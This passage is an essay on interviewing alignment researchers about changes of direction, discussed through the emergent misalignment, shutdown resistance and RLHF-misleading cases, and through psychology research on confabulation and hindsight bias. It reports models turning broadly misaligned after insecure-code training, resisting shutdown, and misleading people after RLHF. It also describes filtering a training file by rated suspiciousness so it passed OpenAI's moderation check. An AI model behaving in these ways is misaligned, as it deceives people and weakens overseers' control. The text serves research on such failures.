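The experiment had already failed once, because OpenAI's automatic check had rejected the team's training file of insecure code. Betley explains in *Finding Emergent Misalignment* that he tried again after removing examples with giveaway names in the code, but that was not enough. He then had GPT-4o rate how suspicious each remaining example would look to a layperson, and searched for the cutoff that kept the most examples while still passing the check. The final file had 6,000 examples. The team later found that the effect is very weak with 2,000 examples, so a slightly stricter check would probably have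 hidden it.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the model, when asked, rated the security of its code 15 out of 100, which was fair, and rated its alignment 40. Betley told his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber, and she proposed asking the model for a napalm recipe. The model refused. They then asked it harmless-sounding questions, such as what it thought about humans and AIs, and eventually it gave a clearly misaligned answer.

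Models produce all sorts of numbers when asked about themselves, but the team had a reason to take a score of 40 seriously. In a short account on X, reproduced in *On Emergent Misalignment*, Betley explains that the team's previous work had found that models could describe habits they had picked up in training. A model trained on risky choices, for example, had called itself "bold". If this model described itself as misaligned, it was worth checking whether it was. Owain Evans gave Quanta Magazine much the same account, using "we".

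In the longer account, the question about alignment comes up for no reason that Betley can recall. The two versions don't contradict each other, but the short one reads like a deduction and leaves out both the accident and the refusal. In critical decision interview terms, the low score is a cue, and the argument about accurate self-descriptions may be a heuristic the team was using at the time or a rationale that Betley supplied afterwards. An interviewer could ask whether anyone mentioned the earlier results when the score came in, though messages from that day would be better evidence.

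The napalm request was the first test of whether the model was really misaligned, and the result was negative because the model refused. Many people would have stopped there, since a model that turns down a dangerous request seems to have kept its safety training. Betley and Sztyber switched to a different kind of question, and none of the accounts explains why. Later comparisons showed that models trained on insecure code behave differently from models trained to comply with harmful requests, which is consistent with the refusal. It is unknown whether anyone saw it that way at the time.

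A side experiment became the main project within about four months. The deadline for the team's previous paper was 1 October 2024, and Betley spent the following month on other work, so the odd score cannot have appeared much before November. The team posted its paper on emergent misalignment in February 2025. No public account records who decided to make the change or what the team stopped doing to make room for it.

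### What the team checked before it published

In that time the team ran several comparisons, each of which ruled out a simpler explanation. The results in the table come from Betley's accounts, the paper's abstract and Quanta Magazine's report.

| Comparison | Simpler explanation it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train on secure code | Any extra training on code disturbs the model | No misalignment |
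| Same kind of insecure code, but the user asks for it for a security class | Writing insecure code is enough, whatever the purpose | No misalignment |
| Train the model to accept harmful requests | The training only removed refusals | Malicious answers to innocent questions were much rarer |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the prompt | The model is damaged across the board | Misaligned only when the trigger is present |
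| Train on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666 | The effect is peculiar to code | Misaligned answers again |

The comparison in which the user asks for insecure code for a security class is probably the strongest. The assistant still writes insecure code and only the user's stated purpose differs, so the cause must be something the model infers from the mismatch between an innocent request and a harmful reply. *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up paper, also lists secure code and educational insecure code as the conditions that did not produce the effect.

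The effect varied by model and by question. GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The 5.9% is a fairer measure of how the model behaves, because researchers tend to select questions that show the effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect less often, and GPT-4o mini didn't show it at all unless a question asked for code. If the team had started with GPT-4o mini because it was cheaper, the project would probably have ended with an uninteresting result.

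Before release, the team ran a survey that hid the real results in a long list of possible ones. The praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans surprised respondents most. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted this kind of generalisation.

Later work supported the team's result. By April 2025, Evans (2025) had reported in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that the effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1 and also appeared in reasoning models and in models not yet trained on human preferences. In June, researchers at Imperial College London found that training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme-sports tips produced misaligned answers 40% of the time, and that the answers were more coherent than those produced by training on insecure code.

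The explanation is less settled. Evans suggests that training rewards malice in one area and nothing keeps the model aligned elsewhere. OpenAI's researchers think that a model learns many personas from its original training text and that the new training amplifies a bad one. They were also able to undo the damage with further training. Both explanations could be right, and neither was available when the team committed itself.

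What an interview could add is mostly about those few weeks between the first score and the plan for a paper:

| What the accounts leave open | Probe question |
|---|---|
| What Betley expected | Before the model answered, what score would have seemed normal to you? |
| What looked wrong | Did you suspect the training file, the wording of your question or the model? |
| The first check | Why napalm? When the model refused, what did you think that meant? |
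| Who doubted it | Who on the team thought this was nothing, and what did they ask to see? |
| What would have ended it | How many ordinary answers in a row would have sent you back to your other work? |
| The commitment | Which comparison did you run first, and had you decided to write a paper by then? |

The interviewer should ask Sztyber and Betley the napalm question separately, because she proposed the check and he ran the experiment. The number of ordinary answers needs particular care because Betley doesn't remember the exact wording of the question that worked, only that he did not sample it a hundred times. At the 5% rate of the version in the paper, twenty attempts would produce only ordinary answers more than a third of the time. After giving his own account, Betley could check any saved conversations from the model's test page to see how long they kept trying.

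### A surprising result that shrank

Interviews about emergent misalignment alone would repeat the mistake of asking only about successes. A useful comparison is a finding about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argued that RLHF can make a model better at convincing people it is right when it is wrong, even if its developers don't intend this. They used what they describe as a standard RLHF pipeline, and ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for 2025.

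In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they consider major bugs in the original study's code. They think these bugs made the training setup unrealistic and very easy to exploit, so that a model could earn a high score without doing what the researchers wanted. After fixing the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

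This falls short of a refutation. They corrected only one experiment, and the ICLR version of their critique calls the evidence from the corrected setup partial, though it argues that the bugs alone are enough to threaten the conclusions. The claim that RLHF can teach models to mislead people may still be true, but the best-known experiment supporting it is now much weaker evidence than it seemed when published.

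When the critics' attempt to build on the paper went badly, they had to decide whether the problem was in their own work or in the paper. The obvious first step was to doubt their own work, but at some point they began to doubt the paper instead. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a copy of the critique on the forum LessWrong, says that they first contacted the paper's author with initial results late the previous year, and again in June with more. The ICLR version mentions only the June contact. An interviewer who relied on that version would miss several months in which the critics already had doubts and were deciding what to do about them.

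For Wen and colleagues, the interviewer would need the same questions as for Betley's team, asked in the same order. What did they expect? What did they see first? Did anything look wrong? The paper's summary starts from an argument, that a model rewarded for persuading people will learn to persuade them, so they may have expected the result. Other questions apply to this case in particular:

- When the first trained model scored well, did anyone read its answers before the human study began?
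- Which parts of the training code had you written, and which had you taken from somewhere else?
- What result would have made you check the reward before anything else?

Chandna and colleagues should describe the day they stopped blaming themselves, and what they had ruled out by then.

Another team recorded its change of mind more carefully than most. In 2023, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind were keen to use contrast-consistent search, a method meant to find what a language model knows without labelled examples. It looks for internal features that behave consistently across a statement and its negation. The team came to think that it finds whatever feature is most prominent. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features unrelated to knowledge can satisfy the method's training objective equally well.

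They also polled five of the six authors, who put their credence above 95% that the method was unlikely to help directly with alignment, and at about 70% that the same was true of the wider family of similar methods. Where they disagreed, they gave a range. An interviewer could start with these numbers and ask each of them what they would have answered six months earlier. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Betley's team seems to have published anything comparable from the time they committed.

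### Comparing the cues

Three cases can't show which cues predict a sound result. They can show which ones would have misled someone.

| | Emergent misalignment | Shutdown resistance | Misleading people after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had people predicted it? | No theory that Evans knew of | Yes, for decades | The paper begins with an argument for it |
| What made it disappear? | A harmless reason for the insecure code | Clearer priorities, in some wordings | Correcting the setup, in one experiment |
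| Did others reproduce the behaviour? | Yes, with new data and models | Yes | Not in the corrected experiment |
| What became of the claim? | It grew | The behaviour stood, but its meaning shrank | It lost much of its support |

The number of checks is a poor guide to whether to trust a surprising result. By July 2025 Palisade had run over a hundred experiments with different prompts, models and settings, and outsiders still found a simpler explanation within weeks. It mattered more whether a check could distinguish between the rival explanations. The tests with a threat of deletion and with shutdown after the task could do this, unlike further variations on the same conflict between instructions.

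The rule from the 2026 post also fails for emergent misalignment. Adding an innocent purpose to the training data made the misbehaviour vanish, much as a clearer prompt made shutdown resistance vanish, but this does not show that emergent misalignment is an artefact. A survival drive should persist when someone rewords the instructions, so the disappearance of shutdown resistance counts against that explanation. Emergent misalignment is the claim that the effects of training on apparently malicious behaviour spread to unrelated situations. Giving a harmless reason for the same code removes the apparent malice, so the result is consistent with the claim. An interviewer who hears "it went away when we changed the wording" should ask what the researcher thought the original result meant before the change.

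The result that held up, in the top row of the table, is the one nobody predicted. Perhaps researchers check a result less harshly when it confirms a danger they have long expected. But this pattern rests on one case against two and could easily be chance, and the shutdown result received hostile checks very quickly. It is still worth asking all three teams, and Nanda, whether they wanted the result to be true on the day they first saw it.

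Reproduction by outsiders separates the cases best, but a team that has to decide before publishing can't use it. The closest substitute is for a second team member to rebuild the experiment without the first member's code. The public accounts don't mention whether anyone did this at Palisade, on Betley's team or on Wen's. Version histories would show it, so the interviewer could check them before asking.

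## Memory, invented reasons and hindsight bias

Almost every question in the interview plans for sparse autoencoders, shutdown resistance and emergent misalignment asks someone to remember something. Nanda would have to recall when he stopped thinking that Palisade's result might be real, and Betley what rating he had expected before the model answered. Both could try honestly and still get it wrong. (People also have motives to look good, but the argument here works even if everyone is sincere.) The strongest objection to the interviews goes like this:

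1. The interviewer relies on researchers remembering why they changed course.
2. People often can't tell what caused a choice, and they supply a plausible reason without noticing that they are guessing.
3. Once people know how something turned out, they misremember what they believed beforehand.
4. So the interview collects the theory a researcher holds today, and whatever cue moved them at the time stays unknown.

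Psychologists have good evidence for the two middle steps, but most of it comes from studies of quick choices by students and shoppers. Critical decision interviews also cover more than reasons.

### Reasons that people make up

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for reasons. When the interviewer suggested it, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried look. The researchers found the effect by accident while trying to influence people with smells, and they aren't sure what causes it. The shoppers could see where each pair lay, but they didn't know that its position had influenced them.

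Nisbett and Wilson think that people asked to explain a decision don't search their memory of it, but report what usually leads someone to make that kind of choice. For example, they might say they preferred a pair of stockings for its weave rather than its position on a table, because weave is a sensible reason to like stockings. Such answers will often be right, because common sense about behaviour is often right, but a stranger could have given the same answers.

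The same article reports a test of this idea. Women read a long file about a job applicant, and the researchers varied five details in it, such as whether the applicant had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and estimated how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings. For intelligence, the readers' estimates correlated at 0.94 with the real effects and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. On these three ratings the readers had almost no idea what had influenced them, and the outsiders did about equally badly.

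Other psychologists later reanalysed these data, objected to the statistical tests and found evidence that the readers did have some access to their reasons. The experiment still suggests a useful standard for interviewers. If somebody who has read only the project's paper could guess a researcher's answer, the answer is no evidence that the researcher remembers anything. Such a reader could guess "It couldn't beat the baseline", but not Shlegeris's memory of walking around an empty classroom, although that detail doesn't explain the decision.

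Nisbett and Wilson admit several weaknesses. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions turned out no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. In some experiments, another factor may have mattered more than the one the researchers varied, so participants who named it would have been right. The results also don't rule out that people could report accurately in some conditions, for instance after coaching or if interrupted in the middle of deciding.

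Research decisions also differ from choosing stockings because people argue about them. A researcher who has spent weeks debating whether to drop a method has had to explain their reasons many times. Nisbett and Wilson report that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could say, with at least some accuracy, how much weight they gave to different factors, and they attribute this to training that taught these professionals how much weight each factor deserves. Alignment researchers also learn what counts as a good reason to stop a project, so their accurate answers may partly repeat what they were taught. The distinction between a stated policy and a cue is meant to detect this.

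Nisbett and Wilson think people are especially likely to overlook events that failed to happen and causes that seem too small for their effects. For example, insomniacs blamed stress or anxiety for their sleeplessness and ignored the overheated bedroom. A researcher explaining a pivot that shaped the next two years will probably look for an equally big reason, and may not consider that a colleague was on holiday that week or that an encouraging result never came.

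Asking directly about a possible influence can lead people to report an effect it didn't have. In another experiment, a power saw made a noise in the corridor while people watched a film. The experimenter apologised and asked whether the noise had affected their ratings, and 55% of these viewers said it had lowered at least one, although it had made no detectable difference. So an interviewer should ask what else was going on that week, without suggesting a particular influence, and let the researcher decide whether any of it mattered.

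### Explaining a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, use a card trick to study invented reasons. A participant looks at photographs of two women and points to the more attractive one. The experimenter hands over the photograph and asks why, but on some trials has secretly swapped it for the other one. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps in a first experiment with 120 people, and 27.5% in a second with 80. The rest of the time they explained a choice they had not made. One participant said the woman looked very kind and was like a good friend. The researchers call this choice blindness.

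Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, quote a corrected figure of 79.6% for the swaps people missed in the first experiment. The correction leaves out every trial after a person's first detection, because catching one swap makes people suspicious and more likely to catch later ones. Before this correction, people noticed 36% of swaps when they could take as long as they liked, and 20% when they had two or five seconds.

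Johansson and colleagues compared 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 explanations of real ones. They counted different kinds of words and used software to look for patterns in word use. Some explanations were fairly long because the experimenter encouraged people to keep talking for up to a minute. The two groups of explanations hardly differed.

This means an interviewer can't tell a remembered reason from an invented one by how it sounds, and shouldn't trust an answer more because it is fluent. It doesn't follow that people also invent the reasons for their real choices. The reasons may sound alike because there are only so many things to say about a face. A research decision is also much harder to swap without people noticing. The Google DeepMind team knows that it gave sparse autoencoders lower priority and didn't double its investment in them. Its members are more likely to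 be wrong about why they made that decision than about what they decided.

### What a guided interview recovered

Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the card trick with a different kind of interview. Thirty management and engineering students each made 15 choices, and the experimenter swapped the photograph in three of those choices. After two of the swaps, the student looked at the photograph and explained the choice, as in the original experiments. After the other swap, the photograph stayed face down while an interviewer took the student back through the choice for 17 to 45 minutes.

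The interviewer first asked the student to hear the original question again and picture the two faces. The interviewer then asked what the student had looked at first, what happened next and how they knew they had decided, but never asked "why" or suggested anything about the faces. Whenever a student started giving explanations, the interviewer led them back to the moment of choosing.

Students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after a guided interview and 16 of 48 (33%) without one. The methods section lists 24 and 46 swapped trials instead, but a difference that small would hardly change the result. The definition of detection matters more, because it includes students who noticed nothing until the experimenter revealed the trick and then picked out the right photograph, sometimes along with wrong ones. The benefit remains under a stricter definition, which counts only students who objected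 immediately or who named the right photograph clearly and without hesitation around the time of the reveal. By that definition, detection was 68% with the interview and 19% without.

The interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped, and presumably hoped that the students would notice. Petitmengin and colleagues checked the transcripts for hints about the faces and argue that an interviewer who wants people to remember will simply do the interview properly. That's reasonable, but the interviewer could have given hints that a transcript doesn't record, such as an expectant pause. The sample is also small, since all the trials come from the same 30 students.

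A bigger limitation is that the experiment tested whether students remembered which face they had chosen, not whether their reasons were true. Repeatedly recalling a face should help anyone recognise it, but a person can recognise a face perfectly while being wrong about why they found it attractive. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that the descriptions of the choice rested on reliable memories, but the evidence supports this much more strongly for what the students saw than for why they chose it.

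The students who missed the swap and accepted the wrong photograph after a guided interview had all chosen by the feeling a face gave them, whereas most of those who caught it had compared features, at least in part. This suggests that hunches will be harder to recover than observations, though it rests on four or five cases. Three of the four accounts that didn't lead to detection were also particularly detailed and consistent, although Petitmengin and colleagues treat consistency as a strong sign that an account is authentic.

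This procedure is close to a critical decision interview, with several passes over one event and questions about what happened instead of why. It is the best experimental support for conducting the interview that way. But it began seconds after the choice, and a memory can change a good deal if the interview takes place months later.

### What people noticed and what moved them

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) offers an account of when people's reports are accurate. People can report what they paid attention to, because it passed through short-term memory, the small store of what a person has in mind at any moment. If asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. Only some of what they attended to reaches long-term memory, and how much they can retrieve later depends on the question.

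According to Ericsson and Simon, many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed asked participants for information that had never been in their memory, such as why they had behaved differently from people in another group or how they would have reacted if something had been different. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

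Both sides cite a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for someone holding one to reach the other, and asked people to find several ways to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third later mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, reported an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Some participants had also seen a useless hint, and all of those people credited it instead of the real one.

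Ericsson and Simon add that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported Maier's hint, and that the people who failed to mention it said the answer had come all at once. So an interviewer has more reason to trust the cues in a researcher's account when the researcher can describe the stages of an idea than when they say it just appeared.

This reply defends part of the critical decision interview. Calling something a cue implies that the person noticed it at the time and that it changed their reading of the situation. People can often report what they noticed, but saying that it changed their reading is a claim about causes, like the ones the stocking shoppers got wrong. If a researcher says, "Every variation gave the same score, and that's why we stopped," the interviewer can put some trust in the memory of the scores, especially if it is specific, but should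 treat the explanation for stopping as a hypothesis.

Ericsson and Simon also argue that people who are asked whether they used subgoals to solve a problem can say "yes" without remembering anything, so the answer is weak evidence. Someone who describes a particular subgoal that fits the way they solved the problem probably does remember it. By the same logic, "Did you think about stopping?" is a weak probe question. "When you thought about stopping, what were you going to work on instead?" is better because it needs a specific answer.

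Pressing people for an answer can lead them to invent one. In one study, a boy could correctly predict which patterns meant a win in a game, but said he didn't know how the winning and losing patterns differed. The experimenters kept asking until he gave them a description, which was wrong. An interviewer has to accept "I don't know", which is difficult after setting aside two hours and with a table to fill in.

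Practice also explains why experts have so little to say about routine cases. They no longer have to think through the steps that a beginner does, so they remember only the result. A senior interpretability researcher may see at once that a plot looks wrong but be unable to say why. A junior colleague who had to work through the same plot slowly could give a better account, at least of what it showed.

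### Scientists and their unexpected results

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar came closest to observing decisions about changes of research direction. In the 1990s he sat in on and recorded meetings at several molecular biology laboratories, so he did not have to rely on what scientists said afterwards. Unexpected findings were common. The scientists usually suspected the experimental method first, and looked for new explanations when the odd results kept appearing. Colleagues' questions often pushed them towards one. When Dunbar later asked how they had reached an idea, they tended to remember the idea but forget much of the reasoning, including analogies that had helped them get there.

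This is stronger evidence for the objection than the stocking study, because it involves real scientists and results they cared about. It also shows that people remember a finding and the conclusion they drew from it better than the steps in between, which are what a critical decision interview is meant to recover.

Ericsson and Simon describe something similar in people who solved block puzzles while thinking aloud. Some had insights that seemed to come from nowhere, but the recordings always showed earlier steps that led up to them. In the Othello project, the attention heads whose pattern Nanda missed may likewise have helped him think of flipping the colours. Asking him can't settle whether they did, but an interviewer could ask what he had looked at in the hour before the idea and leave open which of those things mattered.

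### Remembering an earlier belief

Hindsight bias makes people overrate their own foresight, which distorts what researchers say they believed when they made a decision. Outcome bias, a related tendency, leads people to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew when making it, so it skews opinions about whether the researcher chose well.

Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight in 1975. People read about an obscure historical conflict, and some of them learned how it had ended. Those who knew the ending rated it as having been more likely than the others did, even when Fischhoff told them to answer as if they didn't know. Also in 1975, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had people forecast the results of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, then later asked them to recall their forecasts. People tended to remember giving higher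 chances to the things that happened than they actually had. Other teams have since reproduced the effect many times, and on average it is modest.

A memory can also change when there is no outcome to learn about. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which students wrote essays arguing against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to do this moved towards the position they had defended. The experimenters then asked the students to recall the opinion they had given in writing a week earlier. A control group remembered accurately, but the students who had changed their minds reported that their old opinion was the same as their new one.

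This may be the most worrying result for a study of pivots, since everyone in such a study has changed their mind. A researcher who argued for a new direction in team meetings and talks has done roughly what the students did. The same effect could also explain why some people say they were always sceptical of a method they spent a year on. Others really were sceptical, and an interviewer can't tell the two groups apart without a statement from the time.

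When a researcher wrote down a forecast at the time, an interviewer can measure how far their memory of it has shifted toward the outcome. Suppose a researcher put the chance that a new method would fail at 30%, the method failed, and the researcher now remembers having said 50%. The remembered figure has risen 20 percentage points out of a possible 70, or 29% of the way to certainty. If the method had succeeded, hindsight bias would lower the remembered figure instead. Remembering 20% rather than 30% would be a drop of 10 points out of a possible 30, or 33% of the way to zero.

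A single difference between a recorded forecast and a remembered one proves little, because people also forget. If ten researchers all wrote 30%, and five now remember 50% and five remember 10%, the average hasn't moved, and the errors look like poor memory. Hindsight bias would shift the average towards the actual outcome. Ideally, a study would compare these researchers with others who had made the same forecast but had not yet learned the result. That is easier in a laboratory than in alignment research, where the people who made the forecast are usually the first to learn the result.

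Many abandoned directions never have a clear outcome, so hindsight bias may be weaker for them than in Fischhoff's experiments. But people can treat a change in the field's opinion as an outcome, so the later papers for and against sparse autoencoders could still cause hindsight bias.

Outcome bias affects interviewers as well as researchers. In experiments that Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, people read about decisions, some of them medical, and rated the quality of the thinking behind them. They gave higher ratings when the outcome was good, even though the decision-maker had known the same things in either case. An interviewer may likewise spend an hour on why a team persisted with a project that failed, and five minutes on the same choice in a project that succeeded. Interviewers should ask the same questions about the decision to persist in both cases.

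### From minutes to months

Klein and MacGregor usually chose incidents from the previous three months, but their impression from interviewing was that people still remembered critical incidents quite well after a year or more. These were vivid events, sometimes with lives at stake, and people had thought about and discussed them in the meantime.

Discussing an event keeps it from fading but may also change the memory, because each retelling is a chance to drop a dead end or move a reason forward. The explanation of the shutdown episode became firmer with retelling, which shows that this can happen without anyone being dishonest. Nisbett and Wilson predict that explanations become more stereotyped as the gap between a decision and the report grows, partly because people forget what was present and partly because they add things that should have been.

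Interviewers can test the memories by interviewing the same person about the same event twice, some months apart. Hoffman, Crandall and Shadbolt discussed such retests in a 1998 paper on the critical decision method. In their forest-fire study, Taynor and colleagues held interviews at the scene and again after three and five months, which are suitable intervals for a retest. Suppose a researcher names ten decision points in March and eight in August, and six are the same. The researcher has then repeated 60% of the original points and added two. The new ones could be recovered memories, or they could come from something the researcher has read since March.

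If a researcher gives conflicting accounts in two interviews, at least one is wrong. If the accounts agree, the researcher may remember the event or may have settled on a story about it. A shopper who wrongly credited the weave for their choice of stockings would presumably give the same reason five months later. Agreement about specific details, such as which plot the researcher was looking at, is therefore better evidence of accurate memory than agreement about reasons. High reliability in firefighters' accounts wouldn't automatically carry over to researchers' accounts, because a fire is over in hours or days and has a clear order of events.

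The three-month preference is hard to meet in research. Outsiders first learned of emergent misalignment from the paper, about three months after Betley's strange score. The decision on sparse autoencoders was 21 months old by December 2026. When a decision is slow, the announcement may fall within three months while the first doubts are a year old, and those doubts are the part a paper is least likely to contain.

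Slow decisions are easier to recall in some ways. A team that argues for weeks pays attention to its reasons, and on Ericsson and Simon's account attention makes later reports possible. People also talk to colleagues who can remember what they said. But some of the thinking happens at odd moments, such as on a walk, and Ericsson and Simon suggest that such thoughts are very hard to recall later unless the person said them aloud or labelled them at the time.

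An organisation that wanted good accounts could interview people while projects are still running, for perhaps twenty minutes whenever a team changes its plan. The researchers would not yet know how things turned out, so the outcome could not bias their memory. The interviews would take time, and most would concern projects that nobody later finds interesting. The interviews might also change the decisions, since someone who has to explain a plan aloud may notice that it's bad.

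### Reducing the damage

Researchers already know what happened after their past decisions, but interviewers can avoid reminding them and can order the questions to keep recall separate from reflection.

Asking researchers for their original forecasts before anyone discusses outcomes is sensible but helps only a little, because they already know the outcomes. Those who never put a number on their doubts will also have to make one up. It is better to begin with plans, which people do think about at the time, for example by asking, "When you started retraining the autoencoders, what did you expect to be doing in three months?" The interviewer can then ask for a probability and mark it as a reconstruction. Numbers written down at the time are much more valuable, like the credences the Google DeepMind team published for contrast-consistent search.

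The case for keeping "what if" questions until the end is stronger. Ericsson and Simon point out that an answer about a hypothetical situation can't come from memory, because the situation never happened. The researcher's answer is therefore inference. But asking these questions last can't undo the effect of the "what if" questions that a researcher has been asking privately for a year.

Another remedy, which psychologists developed in the laboratory to reduce hindsight bias, is to ask why the outcome might have been different. In an interview about sparse autoencoders, the interviewer might ask, "In early 2025, what made it seem possible that the method would still win?" One or two reasons are enough, since a person who struggles to find a tenth may conclude that the outcome was inevitable. The question also encourages inference, so the interviewer should ask it after the researcher has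 described the cues. The interviewer could then ask for the earlier forecast again and keep both answers. If a researcher first remembers having been 70% sure that the method would fail, and says 50% after this question, the honest entry is "somewhere between 50% and 70%, from memory".

Going over the timeline more than once probably helps more than any single question. Klein and MacGregor found that it resolved inconsistencies and brought back contextual details, and they note that returning to an event from different points in time has similarly helped eyewitnesses give accurate testimony. They also warn that the interviewer's framework can bias what people recall, because people are poor at noticing what a list has left out. If the prepared questions cover only results, baselines and colleagues, the researcher may answer them all well and never mention that the computing budget was due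 to run out that Friday.

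## Self-justification and what interviewees will say

A researcher who remembers a decision well may still give a misleading account of it, because people like their choices to look sensible. Self-justification means reshaping the memory or account of a choice so that the choice seems reasonable and consistent. It protects a person or a group, and it can start before anyone knows how the choice turned out. Hindsight bias, by contrast, requires a known outcome but no personal stake, which is why it affected people who were only reading about an obscure war.

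Hindsight bias and self-justification are hard to tell apart when a choice turned out well. Both could lead someone who dropped a method that later failed to remember expecting the failure. But suppose a researcher gave a method a 40% chance of working and dropped it, and another laboratory got it to work a year later. Hindsight bias would raise the remembered figure, perhaps to 60%, which makes the decision look worse, while self-justification would lower it, perhaps to 20%, which makes the decision easier to defend.

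| Choice and outcome | Hindsight bias | Self-justification |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped it, and it failed | "I could see it wouldn't work" | "I could see it wouldn't work" |
| Dropped it, and it succeeded | "I could see it had promise" | "Nobody could have known" |
| Kept going, and it succeeded | "I knew it would work" | "I knew it would work" |
| Kept going, and it failed | "I had doubts all along" | "It was a good bet at the time" |

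If hindsight bias and self-justification are equally strong, the researcher may correctly remember 40%, so an accurate figure doesn't prove that an account is unbiased. The two also stop distorting memory in opposite directions when somebody else made the decision. A researcher whose manager ended the project can say "I always believed in it", which is flattering and also fits hindsight bias. The interviewer has to establish who decided before interpreting the direction of an error.

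### How strong is the urge to justify?

The usual explanation for self-justification is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, such as "I have good judgment" and "I chose badly". In a 1956 experiment, Jack Brehm had women rate household products, choose one of two to keep, and rate them again. They rated the chosen product higher the second time and the rejected one lower. In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the ratings could drift apart like this even if choosing changed nothing, because ratings are imprecise and a choice reveals which product the person really preferred. Experiments that correct for this still find a modest effect on average.

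The experiment in which students write an essay against their own opinion has held up less well when repeated. David Vaidis and colleagues ran it again in 39 laboratories with nearly 5,000 people and reported in 2024 that writing the essay shifted students' opinions, but that students who felt free to refuse changed theirs no more than those who didn't. The study in which students misremembered their old opinions used the same kind of essay, so dissonance may not explain its result, even if the misremembering was real.

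Mara Mather, Eldar Shafir and Marcia Johnson had people choose between options that each had good and bad features, then later asked which feature had belonged to which option. Participants' mistakes tended to move good features to the chosen option and bad ones to the rejected option. A researcher might remember only the abandoned method as sensitive to small changes in the data, when both methods were. An interviewer can ask what flaws the new method had on the day the team adopted it.

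The best-known study of people sticking with a failing choice is Barry Staw's, from 1976. About 240 business students played a financial executive at a company with two divisions. Some chose which division would get $10 million, and the others inherited someone else's choice. All of them then learned how both divisions had done over five years and split another $20 million between the divisions. When the chosen division was failing, students who had picked it themselves gave it about $13 million, while those who had inherited the choice gave it about $9 million. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

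Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers repeated the study with 365 Polish speakers (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021). Their participants gave more money to the division that was doing better, regardless of who had made the first choice. The sample was 50% larger than Staw's, so this is a serious failure to replicate. However, the new study left out a step in which Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing. Białek and colleagues reasoned that Staw's hypothesis did not depend on this step and that it might improve memory for the chosen option. For a study of researchers, the written justification may matter most, since anyone who has defended a method in a progress update has done the same thing.

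Other results are mixed. FORRT's replication record *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists one mixed and one failed attempt to reproduce Staw's finding. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. Using methods from experimental economics, Martens and Orzen's *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (2021) found that people reacted differently to bad news when they had made the first investment and the news meant a financial loss. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell's *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (2020) had people work to earn a lottery, then offered them a plainly better one. 23% still kept the worse one, and only about a third of that effect came from a general liking for what they already owned.

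An interviewer therefore shouldn't assume that a researcher who persisted too long was saving face. Some people sometimes do this, but nobody can yet reliably say when.

People may also have a good social reason to persist. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated people who stuck with an earlier investment as more competent, warmer and more confident than people who didn't. The pattern reversed when there was no earlier investment. So a researcher might persist, or describe having persisted as a matter of principle, because it makes a good impression on others, including the interviewer.

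### Evidence for one's own view, psychology for the rival's

The sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay interviewed biochemists about a long dispute over how cells make ATP, the molecule that carries their energy. *Accounting for error* describes how the scientists presented their own views as coming straight from the experiments, but said their rivals were wrong because they were dogmatic, had careers invested in another theory or hadn't bothered to understand. *The truth will out* reports that this pattern occurs more than 60 times in 34 transcripts.

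Both sides did this. A supporter of the theory said it was easy to follow the evidence with no personal stake in the matter, whereas leading opponents had too much invested. An opponent said that no evidence for the theory survived close examination and that people believed it the way they believe their parents' religion.

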